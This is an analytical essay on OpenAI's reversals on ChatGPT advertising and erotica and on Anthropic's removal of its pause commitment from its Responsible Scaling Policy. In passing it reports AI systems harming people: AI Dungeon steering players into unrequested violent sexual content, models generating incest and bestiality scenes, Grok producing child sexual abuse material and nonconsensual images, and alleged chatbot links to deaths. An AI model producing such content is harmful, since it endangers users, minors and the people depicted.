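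Musk supported a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI for becoming one. By then he owned a competitor, xAI, which he had set up as a public benefit corporation. He could answer that he objects to building a company with a charity's assets and donors' money, and that starting one from scratch is different. He made roughly that distinction in a September 2017 email, well before he had a rival company to promote. But his proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla would also have put a charity's work at the service of a company he ran.

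The need for capital explains why investors had to receive a return, but not how much the founders should own. Brockman disclosed at trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, thirty times the sum he had wondered about in 2017. OpenAI could argue that it had to offer shares to keep people whom Google would have paid well, and nobody in 2017 could have known what those shares would be worth. But by October 2025 its leaders could see how much money was at stake, and the entries that Gonzalez Rogers cited all date from eight years earlier.

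## Advertising and adult content in ChatGPT

OpenAI's for-profit structure allowed investors to expect a return, but most ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI could earn money from them by showing ads, and it could attract more of them by letting ChatGPT write erotica. Altman had called ads a "last resort" and said he was proud that OpenAI resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar". By January 2026 the company was preparing to introduce ads and erotica. It launched the ads in February and shelved the erotica in March.

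### What Altman said about ads

Altman made his best-known remarks about ads in a talk on May 1, 2024, recorded in Harvard Business School's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University*. When asked whether OpenAI would ever consider an ad-supported model, he said, as quoted by SmarterX, that he hated ads, that "ads plus AI is sort of uniquely unsettling to me", and that "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us."

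Sam Altman called his hatred of ads a personal bias, but he also argued that they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service". Someone who asks ChatGPT which mattress to buy wants the best mattress, while a company that sells ads earns more if that person clicks on an advertiser's. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) reports that he preferred to have "rich" people keep paying, which would help fund access for everyone else.

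He had never ruled out ads. B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads*, written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, reports that he "wouldn't say never" and thought ads might be plausible for customers who had no other way to get access.

Sam Altman's tone changed in 2025. Search Engine Land reports that in March he still dismissed "traditional ads" but had another kind of product in mind that he would be more excited to try. Later he said there was probably "some cool ad product" that would be "a net win to the user", and admitted that he didn't know what it was. In 2024 he had described the conflict of interest as part of advertising itself, but now he treated it as a design problem that somebody would solve. He cited no user study or experiment, only a hunch that a good version existed. People often talk this way when they are reasoning toward a conclusion they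 want, but also when they are optimistic about solving an engineering problem.

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced its plan to put ads in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of its applications, wrote that the main reason was access, since ads would let more people use ChatGPT without paying or with fewer limits. According to Storyboard18, Altman cited the immense cost of running AI systems and the users who prefer not to pay. Five days after the announcement, the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, defended ads at a panel in Davos. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reports that she argued OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone, not only the part of humanity "who can pay".

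None of these explanations included new evidence about how ads affect people who use a chatbot and, to their credit, OpenAI's leaders didn't pretend otherwise. They put access first but also said that they needed the money. Because they admitted this, their explanation wasn't fully a rationalization, since the need for money probably did contribute to the decision. But they didn't answer Altman's 2024 argument, since higher costs don't reduce a conflict of interest.

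### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI published five principles with the announcement. The most important is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are labeled and kept separate from them. OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, let users turn off personalization, pursue ads only in support of its mission, and put users' trust ahead of revenue.

According to OpenAI's launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (February 9, 2026), the system chooses ads by comparing those that companies have submitted with the topic of the current conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. If several ads fit, the most relevant one appears first. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked their ad but never see the chats. So the privacy promise limits what OpenAI shares with advertisers but still lets OpenAI use the chats to choose ads.

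Some of OpenAI's limits on advertising are more durable than others. It said it would "always" keep answers independent and conversations private. But its promises to show no ads to users it believes are under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics, applied only "during our test." OpenAI also said its Plus and Pro subscriptions would have no ads, but its lasting commitment is only to keep some paid tier ad-free. It could therefore put ads in Plus later without breaking its principles, although many subscribers would feel that it had broken its word.

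The promise about answers preserves something Altman valued in 2024, when he said he liked that people who paid for ChatGPT knew its answers were "not influenced by advertisers". If OpenAI keeps that promise, it will have changed its mind about showing ads but not about letting advertisers influence answers, the practice that worried him most. His wider point about incentives is harder to address with a rule. OpenAI says it does not optimize for the time people spend in ChatGPT, but outsiders can't see what its engineers optimize for.

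The business grew quickly. The revenue figures in this table are annualized, so they show what OpenAI would earn in a year if sales continued at the current rate.

| 2026 | Where OpenAI showed ads, or planned to next | Size of the business |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | United States | Test begins |
| Late March | Canada, Australia and New Zealand next | $100 million |
| May 7 | Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea next | Not stated |
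| August 31 | More than 40 countries | $1 billion, about 20,000 advertisers |
| October | 83 countries | More than 100,000 advertisers |

The March revenue figure comes from The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*, and the August revenue figure comes from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The August country count comes from Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. The October figures and both advertiser counts come from The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

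In late March, OpenAI also reported its first results, saying that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users dismissed few of them. It took this as support for expanding. The results are relevant to Altman's old worry, since users who felt that ChatGPT was working for advertisers would presumably trust it less. But OpenAI had already made the decision, and it gave no numbers. It had called the launch a test without saying what result would end it, whereas with GPT-2 it had named the findings that could change its plans and published readers' credibility scores. Users could also keep trusting ChatGPT for a long time despite a real conflict of interest if they don't notice it.

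That conflict could grow stronger if OpenAI meets its own forecasts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade. With about a billion people using ChatGPT each week, the August rate of $1 billion came to roughly a dollar per user per year. Reaching $100 billion with the same number of users would require a hundred dollars from each.

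OpenAI can't increase its ad revenue that much just by showing more ads. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* relays an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that about 26 percent of ChatGPT's answers already come with an ad. If that is right, putting an ad under every answer would only quadruple the number of ads. Most of the growth would have to come from new users or from ads that are worth far more to advertisers, for instance because OpenAI uses what it knows about people to target them more precisely. Keeping a promise to put trust ahead of revenue costs OpenAI little when ads bring in a dollar per user, but it could cost a great deal if they brought in a hundred.

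### Whether the last resort had come

Altman called ads a last resort in 2024, which didn't rule them out. He can fairly say that circumstances later met the condition he had set, in which case he needn't have changed his mind. But he never said what the condition was, and it can be read in at least two ways.

On the first reading, OpenAI would turn to ads only if it couldn't pay its bills any other way. It was losing money. *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026), a critical commentary from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, connects the reversal with internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) links it to OpenAI's wish to diversify its revenue before a possible stock market listing.

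Yet OpenAI had other, growing sources of money. In the January announcement, Simo called the subscription and enterprise businesses "already strong". The Daily Upside reports that annualized sales had reached $25 billion by February and that OpenAI secured $120 billion from investors soon afterwards. Even in August, ads supplied only about 2.5 percent of its revenue, so the company can't have depended on them to survive that year.

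A defender could answer that an ad business takes years to build, so a company that waits until it is desperate starts too late. That is a good reply if OpenAI's future need for money was fixed, but much of that need came from what it had chosen to spend on computing. According to The Daily Upside, the company had recently told investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, after earlier talk of $1.4 trillion. If OpenAI could cut $800 billion from its plans, it had some choice about how much money it needed. That doesn't settle whether it could have cut enough to do without ads and still competed. Its founders faced the same question about donations.

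The second reading starts from Altman's remark to B&T that ads might suit people who had no other way to get access. ChatGPT had been free for three years before it carried ads, so these people already had access, and ads give them more of it. According to the launch post, people on the free tier can opt out of ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. OpenAI also shows ads to Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month. More messages for people who can't pay is a real benefit and may be worth the ads, but it is a lower standard than Altman's, which was that people had no other way to get access.

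So OpenAI didn't strictly meet the "last resort" condition. If the phrase meant only that ads were acceptable once they would pay for something useful, it had never ruled out much. By August 2026, OpenAI was calling advertising "one pillar" of its business. An honest account of the change would be that Altman still saw the drawback but had come to think the money was worth it. Such a change in priorities or circumstances needs no new evidence about users, but someone has to acknowledge that the drawback remains.

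Anthropic attacked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT in its first Super Bowl campaign, as Mint reports, and has kept Claude free of ads. But it competes with OpenAI for customers and would have gained from the attack whether or not ads do harm, so its disapproval is poor evidence that they do. Staying ad-free may also cost Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. Asianet Newsable puts Anthropic's revenue for the June quarter at $11.6 billion, compared with $6.7 billion for OpenAI, so it had less need of another source. Altman had made a similar argument against ads at Harvard, when he had no ads to sell and no competitor to embarrass. His version is more persuasive because OpenAI stood to lose by it.

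### Erotica, promised and postponed

OpenAI had reasons to avoid erotica before ChatGPT existed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, traces them to early 2021. Executives noticed then that much of the traffic from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, was sexual. The game sometimes steered players into violent sexual exploitation they hadn't asked for. OpenAI removed the game from its platform, and later that year it banned erotic content.

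The safety staff worried mainly that their moderation tools were too imprecise to separate ordinary erotica from illegal or nonconsensual material, and that some people who spent long periods with AI were showing signs of poor mental health. Some employees also feared that erotica would crowd out everything else. By mid-2024 OpenAI was saying publicly that it was exploring how to allow such content in "age-appropriate contexts".

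In August 2025 Altman told the video journalist Cleo Abram that OpenAI could do things that would "juice growth or revenue" but would be misaligned with its long-term goal, and that he was proud of how little it got distracted by them. According to 404 Media, when Abram asked for an example, Altman thought for five seconds before answering, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet."

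About two months later, he announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He presented this as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) contrasted the new policy with his August remark and called the change a pivot.

The two statements are not strictly incompatible. OpenAI planned to allow only erotic text, with no images, voice or video, so the plan did not include an avatar. The company had also been considering the idea for more than a year, so Altman didn't invent the principle about adults that autumn. Some staff also objected to blocking erotica for a reason unrelated to money. They thought it followed the same logic people had once used to ban LGBT content.

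The reason he gave in August for his pride is harder to reconcile with the plan. He had praised OpenAI for passing up products that would raise revenue at the expense of its users' interests, and his example was sexual content. The Journal reports that he has also suggested that explicit content would probably bring growth and extra revenue. He could reasonably answer that erotica serves adults who want it and so isn't misaligned with their interests, but that would conflict with the example he used in August.

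Unlike with ads, he said that something had changed. He claimed that OpenAI had mitigated the "serious mental health issues" enough to relax its restrictions, according to a news report that Instapundit's *UM, THAT’S NICE?* reposts. He was also confident that OpenAI could keep minors out. Other people could check both claims, and if both were true, they would answer most of the staff's worries from 2021.

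### How the plan came apart

OpenAI had introduced a council of advisers on well-being only hours before Altman's post, which also surprised his own employees, according to The Decoder. At a meeting in January 2026, company representatives told the council that the plan was going ahead despite its members' reservations. The members unanimously opposed the plan, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to the adult content. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

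OpenAI's system for keeping minors out of erotic chats estimates people's ages from how they use ChatGPT. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that at one point it mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. At that rate, about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 could have opened erotic chats, though many would never have tried. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

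OpenAI's engineers also had trouble with the models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, models trained on data that included sexual content produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Much the same problem had appeared in AI Dungeon five years earlier.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had also criticized the plan, and OpenAI dismissed her in January. Çelebi (2026) reports that the dismissal followed a male colleague's accusation of sex discrimination, which Beiermeister calls "absolutely false". Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI says it dismissed her over that accusation, not over her opposition to the feature. No public evidence establishes whether her opposition played a part.

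The launch slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. On March 9 OpenAI postponed it again, saying in a statement quoted by Futurism that it wanted to work on higher priorities but still believed in "treating adults like adults". On March 26 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. According to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before making any product decision.

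OpenAI had both financial and reputational reasons to pause its plans for an erotic chatbot indefinitely. Some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that these investors became alarmed after xAI's chatbot Grok generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who hadn't consented. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Sriram (2026), in *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says*, also mentions that the company wanted to focus on its core products. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week.

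The plan was still on hold in September. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found no launch date, and ChatGPT was still refusing requests for erotica.

### Why shelving erotica doesn't prove a change against interest

OpenAI gave up a product that its chief executive had expected to bring in revenue, but this may not have been a change against its interest. By March the investors, who wanted OpenAI to make money, thought the product was a bad bet. A company that cared only about profit might well have dropped it, as might one that had listened to its advisers and looked at the error rate, so the decision is not a strong sign that OpenAI follows the evidence even when doing so reduces its revenue.

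The order of events shows only that the advisers' warning was not enough by itself. They gave it in January at the latest, and OpenAI told them it was going ahead anyway. Something else had contributed by late March, possibly the investors' objections, the trouble with training or the competition for engineers' time. It isn't clear from the reports when each of these reached the people who decided. If the engineers' results came last, this is a case of updating, although a late one.

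OpenAI's call for research is harder to assess. Studying a product's effects on vulnerable people before selling it is sensible, and more cautious than the company's earlier plan to launch and then monitor for long-term effects. But OpenAI didn't say what findings would justify a launch. A company that wanted to drop an embarrassing product without admitting that Altman had been wrong could have issued the same statement.

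One way to check is to see whether OpenAI applies its worry about emotional attachment elsewhere. People can become attached to a chatbot that never mentions sex. In the October announcement, Altman also promised a version of ChatGPT that would act like a friend if users wanted that. When OpenAI postponed the erotica in March, it listed improving ChatGPT's personality and making it more personal and more "proactive" among its priorities. If emotional attachment needs long-term study before OpenAI allows erotica, it is also a reason for care with those features. OpenAI does take some care, training its models to avoid encouraging exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need people in the real world, but it did not postpone the features until the research was done.

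OpenAI also required less evidence for ads than for erotica. It launched ads first, called the launch a test and expanded it within weeks, but it came to want long-term research before deciding anything about erotica. The difference in possible harms justifies some of this, since an unwelcome ad for a meal kit won't put anyone's life at risk. It also explains why OpenAI could rely on age prediction to keep ads away from minors, while that method's errors were a serious obstacle to erotica.

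But the product with less evidence of serious harm was also expected to make far more money. OpenAI forecast $100 billion a year from ads, while investors saw little to gain from erotica. A company trying to avoid harm and a company trying to make money would therefore both have launched the ads and shelved the erotica. Telling these motives apart would require a product that OpenAI expected to be highly profitable and that alarmed its own advisers as much as erotica did.

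## Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), a set of rules on which safeguards it will have in place as its models grow more capable. It committed to pause if the safeguards fell behind the models, until they caught up. This commitment could have put safety in conflict with Anthropic's most profitable work. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, without ever having paused because of it.

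### What the policy required

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version of Anthropic's scaling policy before the change. It paired capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model becomes more dangerous, with required safeguards. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

| Threshold | What a model could do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
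| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3, against misuse and against theft of the weights by attackers other than states |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons program | Probably ASL-4, with details to come |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that Anthropic had made the risk from misaligned goals acceptable |
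| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate progress in AI | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states |

Anthropic committed to treating a model as though it had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. In a footnote, it anticipated long periods when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk, and said it would add the safeguards anyway.

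If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also "pause training" of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need these stronger restrictions. It called the safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

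The commitment also had an exception that depended on what competitors did, which Anthropic widened over time. Williams and Freund, who compared the old and new policies for the research organization GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic then made a serious case to the American government for regulation. So Anthropic had never promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did, but readers had to find the exception in a footnote, and it applied only if a rival was going first.

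### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the language that implied Anthropic would pause, but did not lower any safeguard already in place. The policy lists the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do, mainly keeping the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025. A second list contains what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic does not promise to follow that list alone. Williams and Freund note that security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model is now only on the second list.

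In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. Anthropic (2026) introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal is to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Every three to six months, it will also publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. These reports can cover models that only Anthropic's staff use. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. No model met the first condition when the policy took effect.

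Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will hold back its own until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. This promise may seldom apply. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says Anthropic finds it very hard to know what its competitors' models can do, especially while they are still in training. The delay would also end once Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead.

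### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky published a long personal defense of the new policy on the day Anthropic released it. In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP.

He starts by arguing that it is hard to make good promises about a technology that changes quickly. A binding commitment helps if the people writing it foresee what will matter, but otherwise it makes a company spend effort on the wrong things. He thinks the ASL-3 rules had both effects. Many departments cooperated to stop people from extracting weapons advice from Claude, which he doubts would have happened without the rules. But the rules also led security staff to concentrate on protecting the model weights, partly by limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. He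 worries that duller improvements, which would have protected against more kinds of attack, got too little attention.

Karnofsky expected worse trouble at the higher thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross one of them within two years. He saw no way to protect the models from state hackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or taking steps that would slow the company about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging. He reports enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he was an insider describing the kind of pressure under which people reason toward a conclusion they want.

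The thresholds were also supposed to warn the rest of the world, but they turned out to be too vague for that. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed a low risk of helping someone build a weapon. Nine months later, after paying for a large randomized trial, it still couldn't make a compelling case that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and adds that such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before the studies finish.

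Karnofsky concludes that a company that paused alone would probably be unable to prove to anyone else that it had to. It would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader of a race is in the best position to propose that everyone stop. He accepts that pausing alone might be right someday, but doubts that anyone can write down the right conditions in advance.

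The last part of the argument is weaker than the rest. Anthropic designed the old rule for uncertainty, so it required the company to show that risk was low before going ahead. The gap between the two kinds of proof suggests that a pause would not persuade others, but not that continuing is safe. A company might also pause simply to avoid endangering people itself. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, recognizes the force of this second reason, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

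### Whether anyone changed their mind

Karnofsky may not have changed his mind about the central question. He says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal of these policies. He also says he doesn't think unilateral commitments to pause were ever a good idea. By his own account, he did change his view of how hard it is to choose binding commitments well.

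His earlier writing partly supports him. One critic quoted a report in which he said companies should delay AI if needed to get safeguards ready. But in the same report he suggested letting companies abandon their commitments if a less careful rival was close to overtaking them. METR's original proposal had a similar exception.

The dates count against one of his reasons. He began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and about a year before he could say that the trial had left the question open. So the clearest evidence for the gap can't have led him to his conclusion. It could still have persuaded Anthropic's board, which had approved the changes only "very recently" when Mowshowitz asked.

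The policy may have changed partly because Karnofsky, who had never wanted a unilateral pause, took charge of it, but he needed the agreement of people who had been there from the start. Dario Amodei was chief executive throughout. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, said in press remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, the company blamed the ambiguous evidence, the political climate and the difficulty of meeting the higher standards alone, while Karnofsky put learning from design flaws first. He acknowledges that people at Anthropic tell different stories about what changed. They may all be honest, in which case the company had no single reason for the change.

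Anthropic had always reserved the right to respond to competitors, but the circumstances it had named had not come about, so a defender could not easily say that only circumstances had changed. Anthropic explains that careful developers might fall behind careless ones if they paused, and then admits that "this situation has not yet arisen". It also describes the old policy as a commitment to keep its own risks acceptable "without regard to" what other developers did. That description overlooks the policy's exception for competitors and is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's statement that Anthropic wasn't making "any kind of U-turn".

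In May 2025 Anthropic called the required safeguards achievable, but in February 2026 it said that the strongest of them might be impossible without collective action. It illustrated this with a finding by the research institute RAND that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible". The RAND report was not new evidence, because it was published in 2024 and Anthropic had listed it as guidance in the same policy in which it called the safeguards achievable. Williams and Freund also equate ASL-4 security with RAND's second-highest level, not the highest. Anthropic had left ASL-4 largely undefined, so it may have been expressing a hope more than a finding when it called the safeguards achievable.

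### What employees had said about the promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast", as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. They also told him that they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. These are his recollections of private conversations. His account is more credible because he makes an exception for Karnofsky, who he says always described a weaker commitment.

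When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions under which it "commits to pausing" were "very clear", and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Mowshowitz reports that Hubinger stood by this after version 3.0 appeared. Hubinger says he claimed only that the policy was clear about the conditions for pausing, not that Anthropic would never change them.

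He is right about what the complaint was. But people who ask when a company would pause usually want to know what it will do, and the answer doesn't help them much if the company can rewrite the conditions before meeting them. Hubinger also says his support for these policies always depended on governments turning them into law. He now thinks this is extremely unlikely and that people should therefore expect less from the policies.

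Some of the people who had defended the policy were harder on themselves. Thomas wrote that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this reflected "pretty poor judgement" and counted himself among those who had acted poorly. Another participant told Habryka that Habryka's view of these policies had held up better than his own. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but said he had seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important decisions because of it.

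Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could be right to make the change and still have broken a promise, and he is prepared to accept both. He would rather Anthropic admit now that it won't pause than quietly edit the policy just before releasing a dangerous model. But people had relied on the promise, and he thinks breaking it will make them less willing to trust Anthropic or coordinate with it. A good reason to want out of a promise doesn't by itself release the person who made it, so this complaint would apply even if Anthropic's change of mind were entirely honest and well reasoned.

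Other critics point to money, because many of Anthropic's employees own shares that a long pause could have made much less valuable. Habryka says that the senior employees involved are worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he shares her financial interest. He answers that he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but thinks a company that ignored them would stop being competitive and that other companies would not copy its safety practices. That may be true, but any company that wanted to keep going could make the same argument.

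### The understanding about the frontier

Some critics had heard reassurances from Anthropic before. In its early years, many people in AI safety understood that it would not advance the frontier, meaning it would not push AI beyond what the best existing models could do. Ruben Bloom, one of these critics, remembers employees telling him in 2022 that he should worry less about the company because it "commits to not push the frontier". Mowshowitz had the same impression and says people made major life decisions because of it. By early 2026, he writes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was "very clearly the frontier".

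The evidence for this promise is much weaker than for the commitment to pause. None of the people Mowshowitz quotes produces a document in which Anthropic made it. Habryka, who believes that people at Anthropic did make it, concedes that the evidence is mostly private and looks ambiguous to outsiders. Mowshowitz allows that Anthropic may never strictly have promised this, and that the story may have grown as people repeated it.

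But their belief had some basis. Thomas, who has no obvious reason to exaggerate, wrote that talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more than the RSP in recruiting people who cared about safety. His remark is good evidence that employees talked this way, but not that the company's leaders authorized a promise. If the leaders knew what people believed, as Mowshowitz says they should have, they could have corrected it with little harm except to recruitment. Mowshowitz saw no sign that anyone did.

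### Evidence for and against an honest change

Karnofsky's defense is unusually specific. He names the thresholds that worried him, describes pressure on his own colleagues that makes Anthropic's earlier safety findings look less trustworthy, and takes significant responsibility for the decision. Someone who wanted only a respectable excuse could have cited only the political climate. OpenAI offered no comparable explanation when it introduced ads.

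He is less specific about what would change his mind back. He has a private document describing when a company should pause alone, but outsiders can't hold Anthropic to conditions they haven't seen. Mowshowitz sets himself a clearer standard by promising to say publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost.

Some people who agree with Karnofsky have little reason to flatter Anthropic. Habryka wants the company to stop building more capable models, yet he calls the old policy "obviously unworkable". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it better than the alternatives, which were to keep the commitment and fall behind, or to keep it and rely on the exception. Relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the existing danger, and they preferred that it admit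 what it was going to do. This agreement is good evidence that the old policy had serious faults but weaker evidence about motive, because people can recognize that a promise is faulty and drop it only when keeping it becomes a burden.

Anthropic has not fully accepted the implications of its own argument. If the main problem is that no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should be pressing hard for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in March 2026 that it was doing less than this argument required. They also suggested promises that it could have made with little sacrifice, whatever its competitors did, such as a minimum budget for the goals in its Roadmap. Anthropic's later calls for the industry to slow down together fit its argument better.

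The timing is the strongest evidence of self-interest. For more than two years, the commitment had taken Anthropic some effort and inconvenienced a few customers. The company removed it when its leaders thought they might soon have to choose between breaking it and stopping their main business. Anthropic had already eased a requirement at a convenient moment in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, when it decided that the standard didn't have to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders. It explained that the relevant threats didn't require such protection. Karnofsky has since said that aiming for it would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be sound, but Anthropic published only the safety reason at the time.

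Karnofsky probably believed what he wrote, since he had held much of the same view before the promise became burdensome. It is less clear why the company came to agree with him. Thomas says staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic reissued the old policy with its promise to "pause training" intact. Companies often keep a rule in force while they debate it, so this wasn't a lie. But anyone who joined or defended Anthropic that year because of the promise would have wanted to know that the man in charge of improving the promise was trying to remove it.

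### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and Anthropic lists the changes.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Adds that Anthropic may consider pausing even when no commitment applies |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
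| 3.3 | May 26 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Redefines the threshold for automated research, requires Anthropic to disclose redactions, and guarantees fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

None of these changes restores the commitment to pause. The April changes make the policy somewhat stronger, but saying that Anthropic "may consider" pausing commits it to very little. The Trust's added power matters more, because Anthropic's executives now need its approval to choose their reviewers.

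The new threshold for automated research deserves the most attention. In July, Anthropic decided that a model would not cross it if overall AI progress stayed steady, even if that progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI's help. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a reasonable aim. But crossing it can also trigger an outside review and oblige Anthropic to delay if the company is far enough ahead. Karnofsky complained that under the old policy, thresholds with burdensome consequences put pressure on staff to find that no model had crossed them. The consequences are lighter now, so if he was right, Anthropic should find it easier to say that a model may have crossed this one while the evidence is still unclear.

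## Competition with China as a reason for changing course

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it cited competitors in general. American AI leaders also cite China in particular. They argue that if China would otherwise lead in AI, an American company that holds back only gives power to an authoritarian state.

The argument is strongest when its proponents admit that AI is dangerous. If an American company declines to build a system that governments could use for mass surveillance, and a Chinese laboratory builds it six months later, people still face the danger, but a less accountable government controls the system. Congress could bind both companies if the rival were American, but it can't bind Chinese laboratories, so an American law might only make the whole country hold back alone.

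The argument needs four premises:

- China is close enough to take the lead.
- China won't hold back if the United States does.
- The company's change will affect which country leads.
- A Chinese lead would do more harm than the change.

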